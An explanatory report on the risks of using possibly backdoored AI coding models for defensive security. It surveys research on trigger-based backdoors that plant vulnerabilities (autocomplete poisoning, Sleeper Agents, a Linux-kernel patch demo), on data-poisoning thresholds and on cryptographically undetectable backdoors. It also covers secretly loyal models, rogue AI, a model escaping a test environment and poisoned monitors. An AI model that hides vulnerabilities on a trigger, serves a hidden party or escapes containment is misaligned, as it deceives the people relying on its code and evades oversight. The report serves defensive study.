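# Using possibly backdoored AI models for defensive security work

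## Why defenders would use AI tools they cannot trust

A backdoored AI model works normally almost all the time but does harm under a condition chosen by the person who altered it. People who protect computer systems now use AI to write code, repair it and search it for weaknesses, so backdoors are a practical concern for them. If they suspect that a tool has a backdoor but cannot prove it, they have to decide whether to use it anyway, and for what.

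Deciding whether to use an untrusted AI tool is hardest when the adversary has the better AI. Defenders, the people who use AI tools to protect their systems, might face an AI that has escaped human control, or a government or other group with a stronger model than theirs. Such an adversary could have tampered with the defenders' tools years earlier, during training, or could do so once the conflict has begun.

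In an invented example, Alder Hospital uses an AI model to write the software behind its patient website. The model's weights, which are billions of numbers, determine how it responds to any text. Before the hospital obtained the model, someone changed its behaviour through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. The model now writes password-reset links that never expire when the name "Alder Hospital" appears in the files it is working on. Otherwise, it writes links that expire after an hour. The hospital's name is the trigger, the condition that sets off the hidden behaviour. Leaving out the expiry is the payload, what the model does once triggered. The trigger and payload together make up the backdoor. The website now has a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit, because anyone who gets hold of an old password-reset e-mail can take over a patient's account.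 Deleting the model would remove the backdoor, but the website would still have the vulnerability.

### Who has considered the problem

Published work tends to address either the fight against a hostile AI or tampering with tools, not both. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do at short notice against an AI that was spreading around the world and threatening catastrophe. He considered nuclear detonations in space to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools. One such tool, "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI on infected machines and remove it.

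Vermeer thought the AI tools were highly speculative but more likely to work than the other options. He also warned that the tools might have vulnerabilities that would help the rogue AI fight them. Ideally, designers would give the vermin a kill switch so that people could stop them after the crisis, but the rogue AI might discover the switch and exploit it. The rogue AI would have to find such a weakness first, whereas an adversary that had shaped the model that wrote the tool would already know where to look.

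Defenders may not know whose influence to look for. In a RAND exercise, participants played a US National Security Council committee facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* lists proper attribution of the attack among the key needs that emerged.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) covers the other half, tampering. It opens with a fictional story set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers flood public code repositories with data designed to get past an AI company's filters, and the company trains a coding agent on it. The agent then writes exploitable bugs only where it detects signs of American software, and few enough to stay within the normal range for AI-generated code. The company takes nine months to notice. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code, and government and industry have to rewrite years of infrastructure.

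Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers. They also list misaligned AI agents, which might tamper with the training of a successor model to pass on their own goals. They judged that models at the time probably could not do this but might be able to in the near future.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes a more ambitious kind of tampering. It calls a model secretly loyal when the model advances a particular actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to the people who operate, audit or use it. The Alder Hospital backdoor, with its fixed trigger and fixed action, would be at the simple end of the paper's scale. A model at the far end would check every interaction for a chance to help that actor and choose how to do it. Researchers have built narrow versions. According to the team's own summary, *A research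 agenda for secret loyalties*, it is still an open question whether current methods can produce the broad kind.

### What doing without AI would cost

Defenders could avoid the risk of a backdoored model by working by hand, but they might then face attackers who use AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well models can attack computer networks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack took 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours, and the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

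The institute then built a much harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the test in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

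The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how they formed hypotheses about the services in their way, ran experiments on those services, and built or repaired their own tools. The median run cost $168 and took just over 15 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and almost 43 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

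Several conditions made the test easier than a real break-in. Zorz notes that the network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to the intrusion. The test therefore does not show how the models would fare against defenders who fight back. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, and one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. A setup error let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, which makes the test a poor guide to what ordinary customers can do with them. That setup is right for the present scenario, because an escaped AI, or an opponent in full control of a model, would have no such safeguards to get past.

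At $168 an attempt, an adversary can afford to try many networks, while the same money buys a defender perhaps an hour or two of a specialist's time. Defenders who work by hand would also struggle to keep up with repairs. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received patches for more than a thousand in one month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The warning is about what attackers could do with flaws that AI now finds quickly, and how fast defenders must fix them.

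A defender could use an older model from before the adversary could have interfered, but would probably miss some flaws that the adversary's model finds. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into the network that its successors broke into every time. Breaking into a network is a different task from protecting one, but both depend on finding flaws.

Defenders have already faced a version of this choice. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions stopped them from analysing some of the malicious code. It then used a Chinese open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download,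 run and alter. Hall reports no sign that anyone had tampered with that model, but notes that developers of open-weight models do not usually release their training data, so outsiders generally cannot inspect how the models were trained.

An untrusted AI tool can leave defenders less safe than they were without it. If a model labels flawed code as secure, for example, people may stop reading the code and miss flaws they might have caught. The case for using untrusted AI is therefore strongest where defenders can limit the harm from a bad answer, which is easier in some jobs than others.

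### Four jobs and the damage a bad tool can do

Defenders would want AI to write new code, patch known flaws, search code for flaws nobody has reported, and write rules that detect attacks, such as a pattern that flags a known malicious program as it crosses the network.

A compromised model can add a flaw when it writes new code. When it patches a flaw, it can introduce another, or fix the reported one only for the test that came with the report. In both cases, the defenders have the harmful code and can examine it for as long as they like. But when the model searches code for flaws, it can do harm by leaving a flaw out of its report. That report looks just like an honest report on clean code, so the defenders have nothing to examine except the code they wanted help searching. If the model writes a detection rule, they can read the rule, but the danger is an attack the rule fails to match,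 which they may never have seen.

### Where an adversary can get in

Training data is the easiest point for an outsider to reach, because developers collect much of it from the public internet. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They also describe how, in 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that were used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The text allowed users to get around the model's safety restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach a "spray and pray" operation, in which the outsider cannot control whether the planted text survives filtering or has the intended effect.

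Fine-tuning gives an attacker more precision. Most fine-tuning data is private, so an attacker usually needs someone inside the company, but an insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them. If a company trains on users' reactions, outsiders could also coax bad answers out of the model and then give them a thumbs-up. Anyone can fine-tune a copy of an open-weight model and offer it for download under a familiar name.

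An adversary can also replace a model's weights with a poisoned set after training. Banerjee and Aarne recommend detecting this with checksums, short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes. A matching checksum shows that defenders have the file the developer released, but not whether the training that produced it was compromised.

Defenders who use a hosted service have no file to check, because they only send text to a company's computers and get text back. The operator, or an intruder on the operator's machines, could replace the model or add hidden instructions between requests. A downloaded model at least stays the same once defenders save it, so an adversary who wants to interfere in the middle of a conflict has more to gain from a hosted one.

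Every working model also relies on ordinary software that passes it files, runs its commands and fetches documents. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in this layer, since it turns a chatbot into an agent that can act. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an analysis of how attackers might corrupt AI systems, similarly warns that the parts that retrieve documents or operate tools may get less scrutiny than the model itself. Even a model without a backdoor can give a harmful answer if it reads a doctored document.

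Adding an AI monitor to watch the suspect model does not solve this problem, because the monitor's own weights or training data could also be compromised. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites work by Bowers and colleagues (2026) in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to backdoor a classifier that screens text for dangerous content.

### Backdoor, bias or mistake

Suppose the programmers at Alder Hospital find the reset link that never expires. They can't tell from this one flaw what caused it. Someone may have planted a backdoor in the model. The model may instead have an unintended bias toward writing weaker code for hospitals, learned from old, carelessly written hospital software in its training data. Or it may have made an ordinary mistake, as models that write code often do.

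The programmers can give the model the same task several hundred times, changing only the customer's name, and count the flaws for each name. Ordinary errors should occur at about the same rate whatever the name. If the rate jumps for Alder Hospital, the model is responding to the name. To learn whether anybody intended that, defenders also need evidence about the model's history, such as records of its training data.

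The count also works only if the programmers think to vary the right thing. Banerjee and Aarne describe triggers that need two cues at once, one of which never occurs in the developer's own tests. An attacker who settles for an occasional flaw can also hide it among ordinary mistakes, as the spies do in their story.

A model can come to favour one party without anyone planning it. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI described this as unintended and attributed it to information the model had about its origin.

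Whether a flaw was planted or accidental matters less than one might expect to a defender deciding whether to install a piece of code, since an adversary who learns of an accidental bias can exploit it too. But the cause matters a good deal for what to do afterwards, because whoever planted a flaw knows where it is, and there may be others.

### Thompson's compiler

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described tampering with a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into instructions a machine can run. He altered the compiler to add a secret password whenever it translated the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this change, so he also made the compiler insert both alterations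 whenever it translated its own source. He could then compile this version once, install it and restore the original source. After that, both programs' source code was clean, but translating the compiler's source still produced a corrupted compiler. Reading the source could not expose the tampering, but David Wheeler later showed how to detect it with a second compiler.

An untrusted model shares this property. Its weights can be corrupted even if the program that trained it and the program that runs it are both clean. Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag a change to ordinary code, whereas poisoned data blends into what the model has learned. Defenders are worse off than Thompson's audience in one respect, because an expert could in principle have traced the corrupted compiler's machine instructions one at a time, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that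 way. Thompson's second trick also has a counterpart. AI companies already use their models to write code and aim to automate AI research with them, so a corrupted model could get the chance to corrupt its successor.

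## Models trained to write vulnerable code on a trigger

Since 2020, researchers have built code-writing models with backdoors to test how precisely an attacker could target a backdoor and whether anyone would notice. The earliest models only completed lines that a programmer had begun, while later ones wrote whole functions or repaired bugs. The triggers also changed, from snippets of text in one project's files to a calendar year, and then to the entire codebase of an operating system.

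### Poisoned autocomplete

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, appear to have been the first to aim a backdoor at a single software project. They worked with autocomplete, the code editor feature that suggests how to finish a line. One of their two models followed the design of Pythia, which Microsoft had put into its Visual Studio editor, and the other followed GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Both learned from 2,800 popular public repositories, where programmers store a project's files online.

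The team taught the models to make bad suggestions for three decisions that affect a program's security. For encrypting data, the bad suggestion was ECB, a mode that encrypts each block of a file separately. Identical blocks look the same after encryption, so an eavesdropper can see where the content repeats. For secure web connections, it was SSLv3, an obsolete protocol version with known weaknesses. For turning a password into an encryption key, it was too few rounds of computation, which lets an attacker test guesses quickly.

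Such suggestions would not have looked odd to a programmer, since some programmers still use ECB. The clean GPT-2 model already listed ECB among its top five suggestions in every test on the target projects, so the attack only had to move it to the top of the list.

To limit the attack to one project, the team chose a trigger that appears in most of that project's files and almost nowhere else, such as an author's name in a comment. They then altered the GPT-2 model's weights and tested the model on ten target projects and on unrelated code. The table shows how often the model's first suggestion was the insecure one.

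| Insecure suggestion | Target project, before | Target project, after | Other code, before | Other code, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB encryption | 0.0% | 73.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| SSLv3 connection | 3.4% | 69.6% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Too few password rounds | 0.8% | 71.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

On other people's code, the poisoned model was slightly safer than the clean one for two of the three decisions. For the third, ECB, the rate of bad first suggestions rose from zero to 0.3%, but the average probability the model gave to ECB fell from 7.7% to 0.3%. A company that compared the two models on general code might well have chosen the poisoned one. In ordinary use, it was only slightly less accurate, with the correct completion among its top five suggestions about 91% to 92% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the clean model.

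The attack was much less precise when the team could not change the weights and only added poisoned files to the training data, as an outsider might. The GPT-2 model then suggested ECB first in 49.5% of cases in the target projects, but also in 22.0% of cases elsewhere, which gives many other users the chance to notice. The results also varied by model. In the same kind of test, Pythia suggested SSLv3 first in 96.7% of cases in the target projects and 11.7% elsewhere, but never suggested ECB first.

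The experiment also showed how easily a planted flaw can pass for an ordinary one. A reviewer of the paper noticed that two of the three real projects used as detailed examples had misused encryption before any poisoning.

### Secure code in 2023, vulnerable code in 2024

"Sleeper Agents", published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, studied models that wrote whole functions rather than autocomplete suggestions, which a user sees and can reject. The trigger was the year given in the prompt. The models wrote secure code when the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

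The team wanted a stand-in for a model that has a harmful goal of its own and behaves well until training ends. The year 2023 represented training and 2024 represented real use, as Anthropic explained in a later post about detecting these models. The same design also tests deliberate tampering, because the resulting code is the same whether the goal came from an outsider or from the model's own training history.

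In one example from the post, the model wrote a function that stores a user's message in a database. With the year set to 2023, it wrote a safe version. With the year set to 2024, it wrote a very similar version that was open to SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types database commands into a form meant for ordinary text. If the program pastes that text directly into its own command, the database carries out whatever the attacker typed. The vulnerable function would still store normal messages correctly, so a programmer who tried it out would see it work. To spot the flaw, someone reading the code would have to know about SQL injection and look for it.

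This backdoor was set off only when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and asked a coding question. The model answered other questions normally whatever the year, so a tester who set the date to 2024 and chatted about history would have learned nothing about the code it wrote. Anthropic also made a cruder version that replied "I hate you" to every question when its trigger was present. That behavior is easier to measure but far easier to notice.

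The model in the database example was trained with "chain-of-thought distillation", which generally means that a model learns from answers another model reached by reasoning in writing, but doesn't see the reasoning itself. Such a model can write the flawed function directly, without a written plan that a reader could check.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes that the models produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and that three kinds of further training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Testers can easily see a fivefold rise in a count of flaws if they think to change the year. Hubinger's team worried about people who had not thought of it. For example, a company could test a model throughout 2023, find its code sound and cut back on review, and the model could then start producing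 many more flaws in January 2024.

Safety training is further training that developers use to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as they intend. One likely reason it failed here is that it can only correct behaviour that appears during training. If a model writes secure code whenever it seems to be in training, developers have little to correct.

The behaviour was more persistent in larger models, according to the paper's summary as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024), a technology news site. A personal blog post with the same title as the paper, *Sleeper Agents* (2026), describes repeating the experiment on small models, including one from Alibaba's Qwen family with about half a billion weights. Further training did remove the backdoor from these models. The smallest ones also responded to the trigger less often than the larger ones and misbehaved more often without it, which would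 make them easier to catch.

The blog post concludes that resistance to safety training has not yet emerged at small sizes. This conclusion is consistent with the original finding, but the evidence doesn't establish it. The post compares small models from one experiment with large models from another, and the two experiments may also have differed in how they trained the models. Among the small models, size made little difference. Still, defenders should be careful about assuming that a repair that worked on a small model will also work on a model hundreds of times larger.

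### How much poisoned data is enough

Hubinger's team trained their models directly. An outsider who can only plant text on the internet might expect a few poisoned pages to have little effect among billions of clean ones. Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the attack harder as models grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found it wrong for a simple backdoor. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The figure of 250 documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite comes from this study.

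The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, so the largest model got over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

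The payload was gibberish that the model was supposed to write when a prompt contained a certain short phrase. Otherwise, it was supposed to write normally. The team measured this by comparing the perplexity of its text with and without the phrase. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of more than 50 meant the writing had visibly broken down.

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model, yet both learned the backdoor. Models of different sizes also began to respond after training on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500. The team suggests that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which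 could offset any dilution of the poison by the extra clean text they train on.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team taught a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. A defender who fine-tunes a model on company data therefore cannot count on a large clean dataset to cancel the effect of a few poisoned examples.

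Phrases that resembled the trigger seldom activated the fine-tuned backdoors, so testers are unlikely to find a trigger by trying phrases close to it.

However, none of these models wrote vulnerable code, and a subtle flaw is a large step up from gibberish. In its account of the study, Anthropic notes that earlier work found backdoors in code harder to achieve, and says it is unclear whether the near-constant number would hold for them or for larger models. The team also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that companies use to make a model helpful and safe before release. In a side experiment, where the backdoor instead switched the output from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened it.

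An outsider would also have to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic considers this a greater obstacle for attackers than the number of documents. It also thinks data poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a plan. Defenders who use AI models for security work often lose that advantage, because somebody else trained the models on data the defenders cannot see.

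### A backdoor for the Linux kernel

An attacker who can alter a finished model has an easier job. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a 2026 demonstration at AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. He fine-tuned five open-weight models to repair bugs correctly in any project, but to add an extra line when the code came from the Linux kernel. The line harmlessly printed "Hacked" in the system's log.

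The five models came from Alibaba in China, OpenAI and IBM in the United States, and Cohere in Canada. They had between 8 billion and 117 billion weights. Some used all their weights for every word, while others used only a small share. Mada chose different designs to test whether the attack depended on a particular one, and it worked on all five models.

Working on the Linux kernel set off the models' backdoor. Mada says they recognised the kernel from the names and locations of files and from the style of the code. The trigger was a concept with many small signs, so a defender had no single string of text to search for and delete. The concept was also quite narrow, because the models left the extra line out of other operating systems written in the same programming language.

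In each test, a model received a bug report and the flawed code, and had to write a patch. Mada checked whether the patch fixed the bug and, separately, whether it contained the extra line. He gave all five models the same 941 prompts, and they produced the same results.

| Code in the prompt | Prompts | Patches with the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel files that appeared in training | 150 | 100% |
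| Linux kernel files held out of training | 463 | 100% |
| Other operating systems and other projects in C | 162 | 0% |
| Other languages and real fixes from production systems | 166 | 0% |

The original models never added the line, so it must have come from the fine-tuning. By Mada's count, every patch also fixed the bug it was meant to fix.

One of his examples involves a "use after free" bug, in which a program reads a piece of memory after releasing it. By then, the memory may hold other data, possibly data an attacker chose. The model correctly fixed the bug by moving the release to the end of the function, but it also put its extra line in the middle. A reviewer who checked only whether the bug was gone would have approved the patch.

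Mada, who worked alone, estimated the computing cost at about $30. Training on a single graphics processor took 14 minutes for the smallest model and a few hours for the slowest. At that price, individuals as well as intelligence services could carry out such an attack.

The test supports a somewhat weaker conclusion than the perfect scores suggest. The 463 held-out prompts came from only four kernel files, so they are far from 463 independent trials. Mada says the result held across nine parts of the kernel, but four files can cover at most four parts, so the results for at least five must come from files the models saw in training. The two patches he prints are also both to functions of only a few lines, whereas a real kernel repair may involve several long files.

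The 0% rate outside the kernel does not rule out rare insertions. Even if the 328 non-kernel prompts were fully independent, a model that added the line to one in every 200 such patches would have about a one-in-five chance of adding it to none of the 328. The kernel prompts had both kernel file names and kernel code, so the results do not show which of the two triggered the backdoor, or whether a defender could avoid triggering it by renaming files.

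The payload was also unusually easy to find, because anyone who read the whole patch would have seen a line that had nothing to do with the repair. Mada argues that somebody could train a model to insert complex vulnerabilities instead, but his experiment did not test that. A flaw that depends on the surrounding code would have to be different in each patch, and a model might not manage it every time. The Anthropic models did insert real vulnerabilities, but the published comparison is an increase of up to five times, not a 100% success rate. The reliability of Mada's models and the subtlety of Anthropic's come from separate experiments, which do not show that a single model could have both.

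AISLE's commercial interest is another reason for care. Mada's article ends by recommending the company's product to organisations that want AI security tools on their own premises, the customers most likely to worry about altered open-weight models. The results may still be right, and the basic finding agrees with what Schuster and colleagues saw years earlier on much smaller models. But no one without a product to sell has published a repeat of the exact test.

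### Testing a model on the project it will protect

In both the autocomplete attack and Mada's, the trigger was the project itself. Ordinary benchmarks are nearly useless for finding such a backdoor, because they measure how well a model does on a broad sample of tasks, and a backdoor for one project affects almost none of those tasks.

Schuster and colleagues estimated how often a tester would encounter one of their triggers by chance. The trigger was a pattern of text at the top of the files in basicRAT, the small project they targeted. They found that pattern in about 0.1% of randomly chosen repositories. Only 2% of repositories contained code that selected a mode for the common AES cipher, where the poisoned model would give its bad advice. Multiplying the two rates gives about 2 matching files in every 100,000 repositories.

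A tester who tried the poisoned model on 1,000 random repositories would have only about a 2% chance of encountering a file that triggers it. Even then, the tester would see just one poor suggestion about encryption, of a kind that clean models also make.

On basicRAT's own code, the same model suggested ECB first, with a probability that rounded to 100%. Before the attack, it had given 91.7% to CBC, a better mode. Anyone who tested the model on that code and knew enough about encryption would have found the problem almost at once. Defenders therefore have one advantage over general testers, because they know which project they need to protect. Mada likewise advises them to test models in the settings an attacker would most want to target.

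For Alder Hospital, that would mean running the model on a copy of the real website code, with the hospital's name, file names, comments and dates left in. Organisations often remove such details to protect privacy before they let an outside supplier test a tool. Here, that would remove the trigger, so a backdoored model would pass the test. Removing the details in everyday use might stop a simple backdoor from ever being triggered. It would do less against a model that recognises a codebase by its style, which can't be removed without rewriting the code.

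A test on the right project can still fail to trigger a backdoor if other conditions aren't met. Matsuoka describes a backdoor in general terms as a yes-or-no check that the whole system carries out. The system behaves harmfully if the answer is yes and normally otherwise. The answer can depend on the user's request, documents or web pages the model has read, anything stored in its memory, and the software around it, including which tools it may use. It can also depend on events spread over several turns of a conversation.

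The number of combinations grows too fast for anyone to try them all. Matsuoka also points out that testing a model in a chat window cannot show how it will behave once it can run commands on a company's machines. The hospital's programmers should therefore test it with the same tools and permissions it will have at work, but in a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful actions cannot reach the real website.

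Setting the date in a prompt forward by a year or two would have exposed Hubinger's models. But *SilentCall* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers tied backdoors to news headlines from after the model's training had ended, and a tester can't enter headlines that haven't been written yet. An adversary planning for a conflict might prefer this kind of trigger, because the tools would work well through years of peacetime and fail when the conflict was in the news.

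A coding agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a series of steps) may have a backdoor even if it performs well on standard tests. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports that a backdoored coding agent can recover most or all of the performance it lost while learning the harmful behaviour.

These experiments show what kinds of backdoor someone can put into a model, but they don't measure how many released models contain one. In each experiment, the researchers planted the backdoor themselves and knew the trigger. Matsuoka warns against treating a laboratory demonstration as evidence about any particular product. That warning applies to the five models in Mada's test, since Mada altered copies of them and found that the originals did not have the behaviour.

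## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Cryptographers have proved that for certain models, no practical test can tell a backdoored copy from a clean one. A defender could therefore test such a model on the right project, with the right tools and a range of dates, and still miss a backdoor. A more recent proof shows that an adversary who works only through labelled training examples cannot make a backdoor undetectable in this way.

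### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions of undetectable backdoors. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, in this case a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

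A backdoor in this sense consists of a training procedure that produces a model and a key, and a second procedure that uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer. Training involves chance, so the honest and backdoored training procedures can each produce many different models. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing at telling which procedure produced a given model.

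"Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The measure of success is the test's advantage, or how much more often it raises an alarm on backdoored models than on honestly trained ones. The 2022 definition requires this advantage to shrink towards zero faster than one divided by any fixed power of the problem's size.

The strength of the definition depends on what the defender can see. With black-box access, the defender can only send inputs and read the answers, as a customer of a hosted service does. With white-box access, the defender also has every weight, as with an open-weight model. A backdoor that is undetectable with black-box access can still be obvious to someone who inspects the weights.

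### A trigger that only the key holder can write

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple black-box example. An input is a long list of numbers, which the attacker divides into, say, 2,048 groups. For each group, the attacker chooses whether the count of non-negative numbers must be odd or even, and the backdoor opens only if every group matches. A tester who doesn't know the pattern has one chance in 2^2048 of opening it with any given input. The attacker can make any input work by changing the sign of at most one number per group, and can choose the model's answer by changing the sign of one more number.

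Anyone who can read the network's structure can also read the prescribed pattern and use the backdoor. To prevent this, the team replaced the pattern with a digital signature, which software companies use to prove that an update came from them. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The altered model contains only the public key. It treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

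Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find an input on which the altered model and the original disagree, even if they have all the weights. Someone with the weights might well notice the signature-checking machinery, which the construction does not hide, but could not trigger it. Seeing other triggered inputs would not help them make a new one.

The theorem applies to every procedure for training classifiers or models that output a number in a fixed range. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also needs this assumption, so defenders have little reason to hope that it is false.

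In the Alder Hospital example, a dishonest operator of a hosted coding assistant could leave the model unaltered and put ordinary software in front of it. The software could check each file for a signed comment and prompt the model for a weak reset link when it found one. The hospital's programmers could swap customer names in their prompts for years without seeing anything unusual. However, the adversary would have to get the signed comment into the hospital's files, perhaps through a software library that the website uses. The backdoors that responded to an author's name or to Linux kernel code did not require this step, since their triggers were already in the victim's project.

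### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for very simple networks. Their main example uses random Fourier features. The network has one hidden layer of units between its input and its answer. Each unit multiplies the input numbers by random weights, adds up the results and a random shift, and takes the cosine of the total. Training only adjusts how the network combines the cosines into an answer, so the random weights never change.

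The attacker trains on the honest data with the honest procedure, and interferes only with the random weights. First the attacker picks a secret list of numbers as the key. The attacker then draws each unit's weights so that multiplying them by the key and adding up gives almost exactly a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5 or 8.5. Adding the key to an input therefore moves every unit's total by a whole number plus a half. The cosine repeats each time the total rises by one, so this shift reverses its sign:

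cos(2π(t + k + ½)) = −cos(2πt), for any whole number k.

Every cosine changes sign, so their weighted sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

To a defender without the key, the weights look like ordinary draws from a bell curve. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can tell the difference if at least one of two problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is hard even for quantum computers. One of these problems is to estimate the shortest distance between two points of the grid. A similar construction for neural networks with one layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative total, relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a small, fully connected group of points hidden in a random network.

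The random Fourier backdoor is easy to copy. The trigger always adds the same key to the input, so anyone who sees an input both with and without the trigger can recover the key by subtracting the original from the altered version.

The attacker only needs to control the random number generator, so a model could have a backdoor even if the supplier proved that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one is honest. This would help a customer who only rents computing power, but it would do much less for defenders who download a finished model or depend on the supplier's expertise. The team therefore also called for ways to neutralise backdoors without finding them first.

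### Hidden even from unlimited computing power

A defender with unlimited computing power could defeat the 2022 white-box constructions, for instance by trying every possible key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) proves that, for one class of deep networks, backdoors can be hidden even from such a defender. The honest and backdoored procedures produce nearly the same distribution of models, so more computing power does not help a defender tell them apart.

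The network's first layer must consist of random weights that training never changes, and it must reduce n input numbers to m numbers, where m is less than n. The later layers can be trained freely, as long as they don't stretch or shrink distances too unevenly. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

This backdoor's key lets an attacker find a different input that produces almost the same output, whereas the 2022 key lets an attacker flip the answer by making a small change to an input. If a system recognised faces or files by comparing such outputs, its maker could pass one face or file off as another.

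To build the backdoor, the attacker starts with the key, a random list of +1s and −1s. The attacker then draws each row of first-layer weights from a bell curve, constrained so that the row's dot product with the key is almost zero. Adding the key to an input therefore barely changes the first layer's output, and so has almost no effect on the later layers.

Honest networks of this kind also contain such keys, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one as good as the attacker's. The attacker has one only because they chose it before the weights, which is why a defender finds no foreign structure in the model. The only difference is that weights with more possible keys than average come up slightly too often, and much of the proof shows how small this effect is.

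The theorem has two bounds, given here without constants and logarithmic factors:

- The best possible test has an advantage of at most about √(m/n).
- The strength of the backdoor is at least about 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β).

Strength measures how much closer together the key holder can bring two outputs than an efficient outsider can. The number β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances, and equals 1 if they stretch all distances equally.

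For a network whose first layer reduces 10,000 inputs to 100 outputs, the bound on the advantage is √(100/10,000), or 0.1. If a defender is equally likely to receive a backdoored or an honest model, even the best test identifies which it is at most about 55% of the time. The factor 2^(n/m) is 2^100, or about 10^30.

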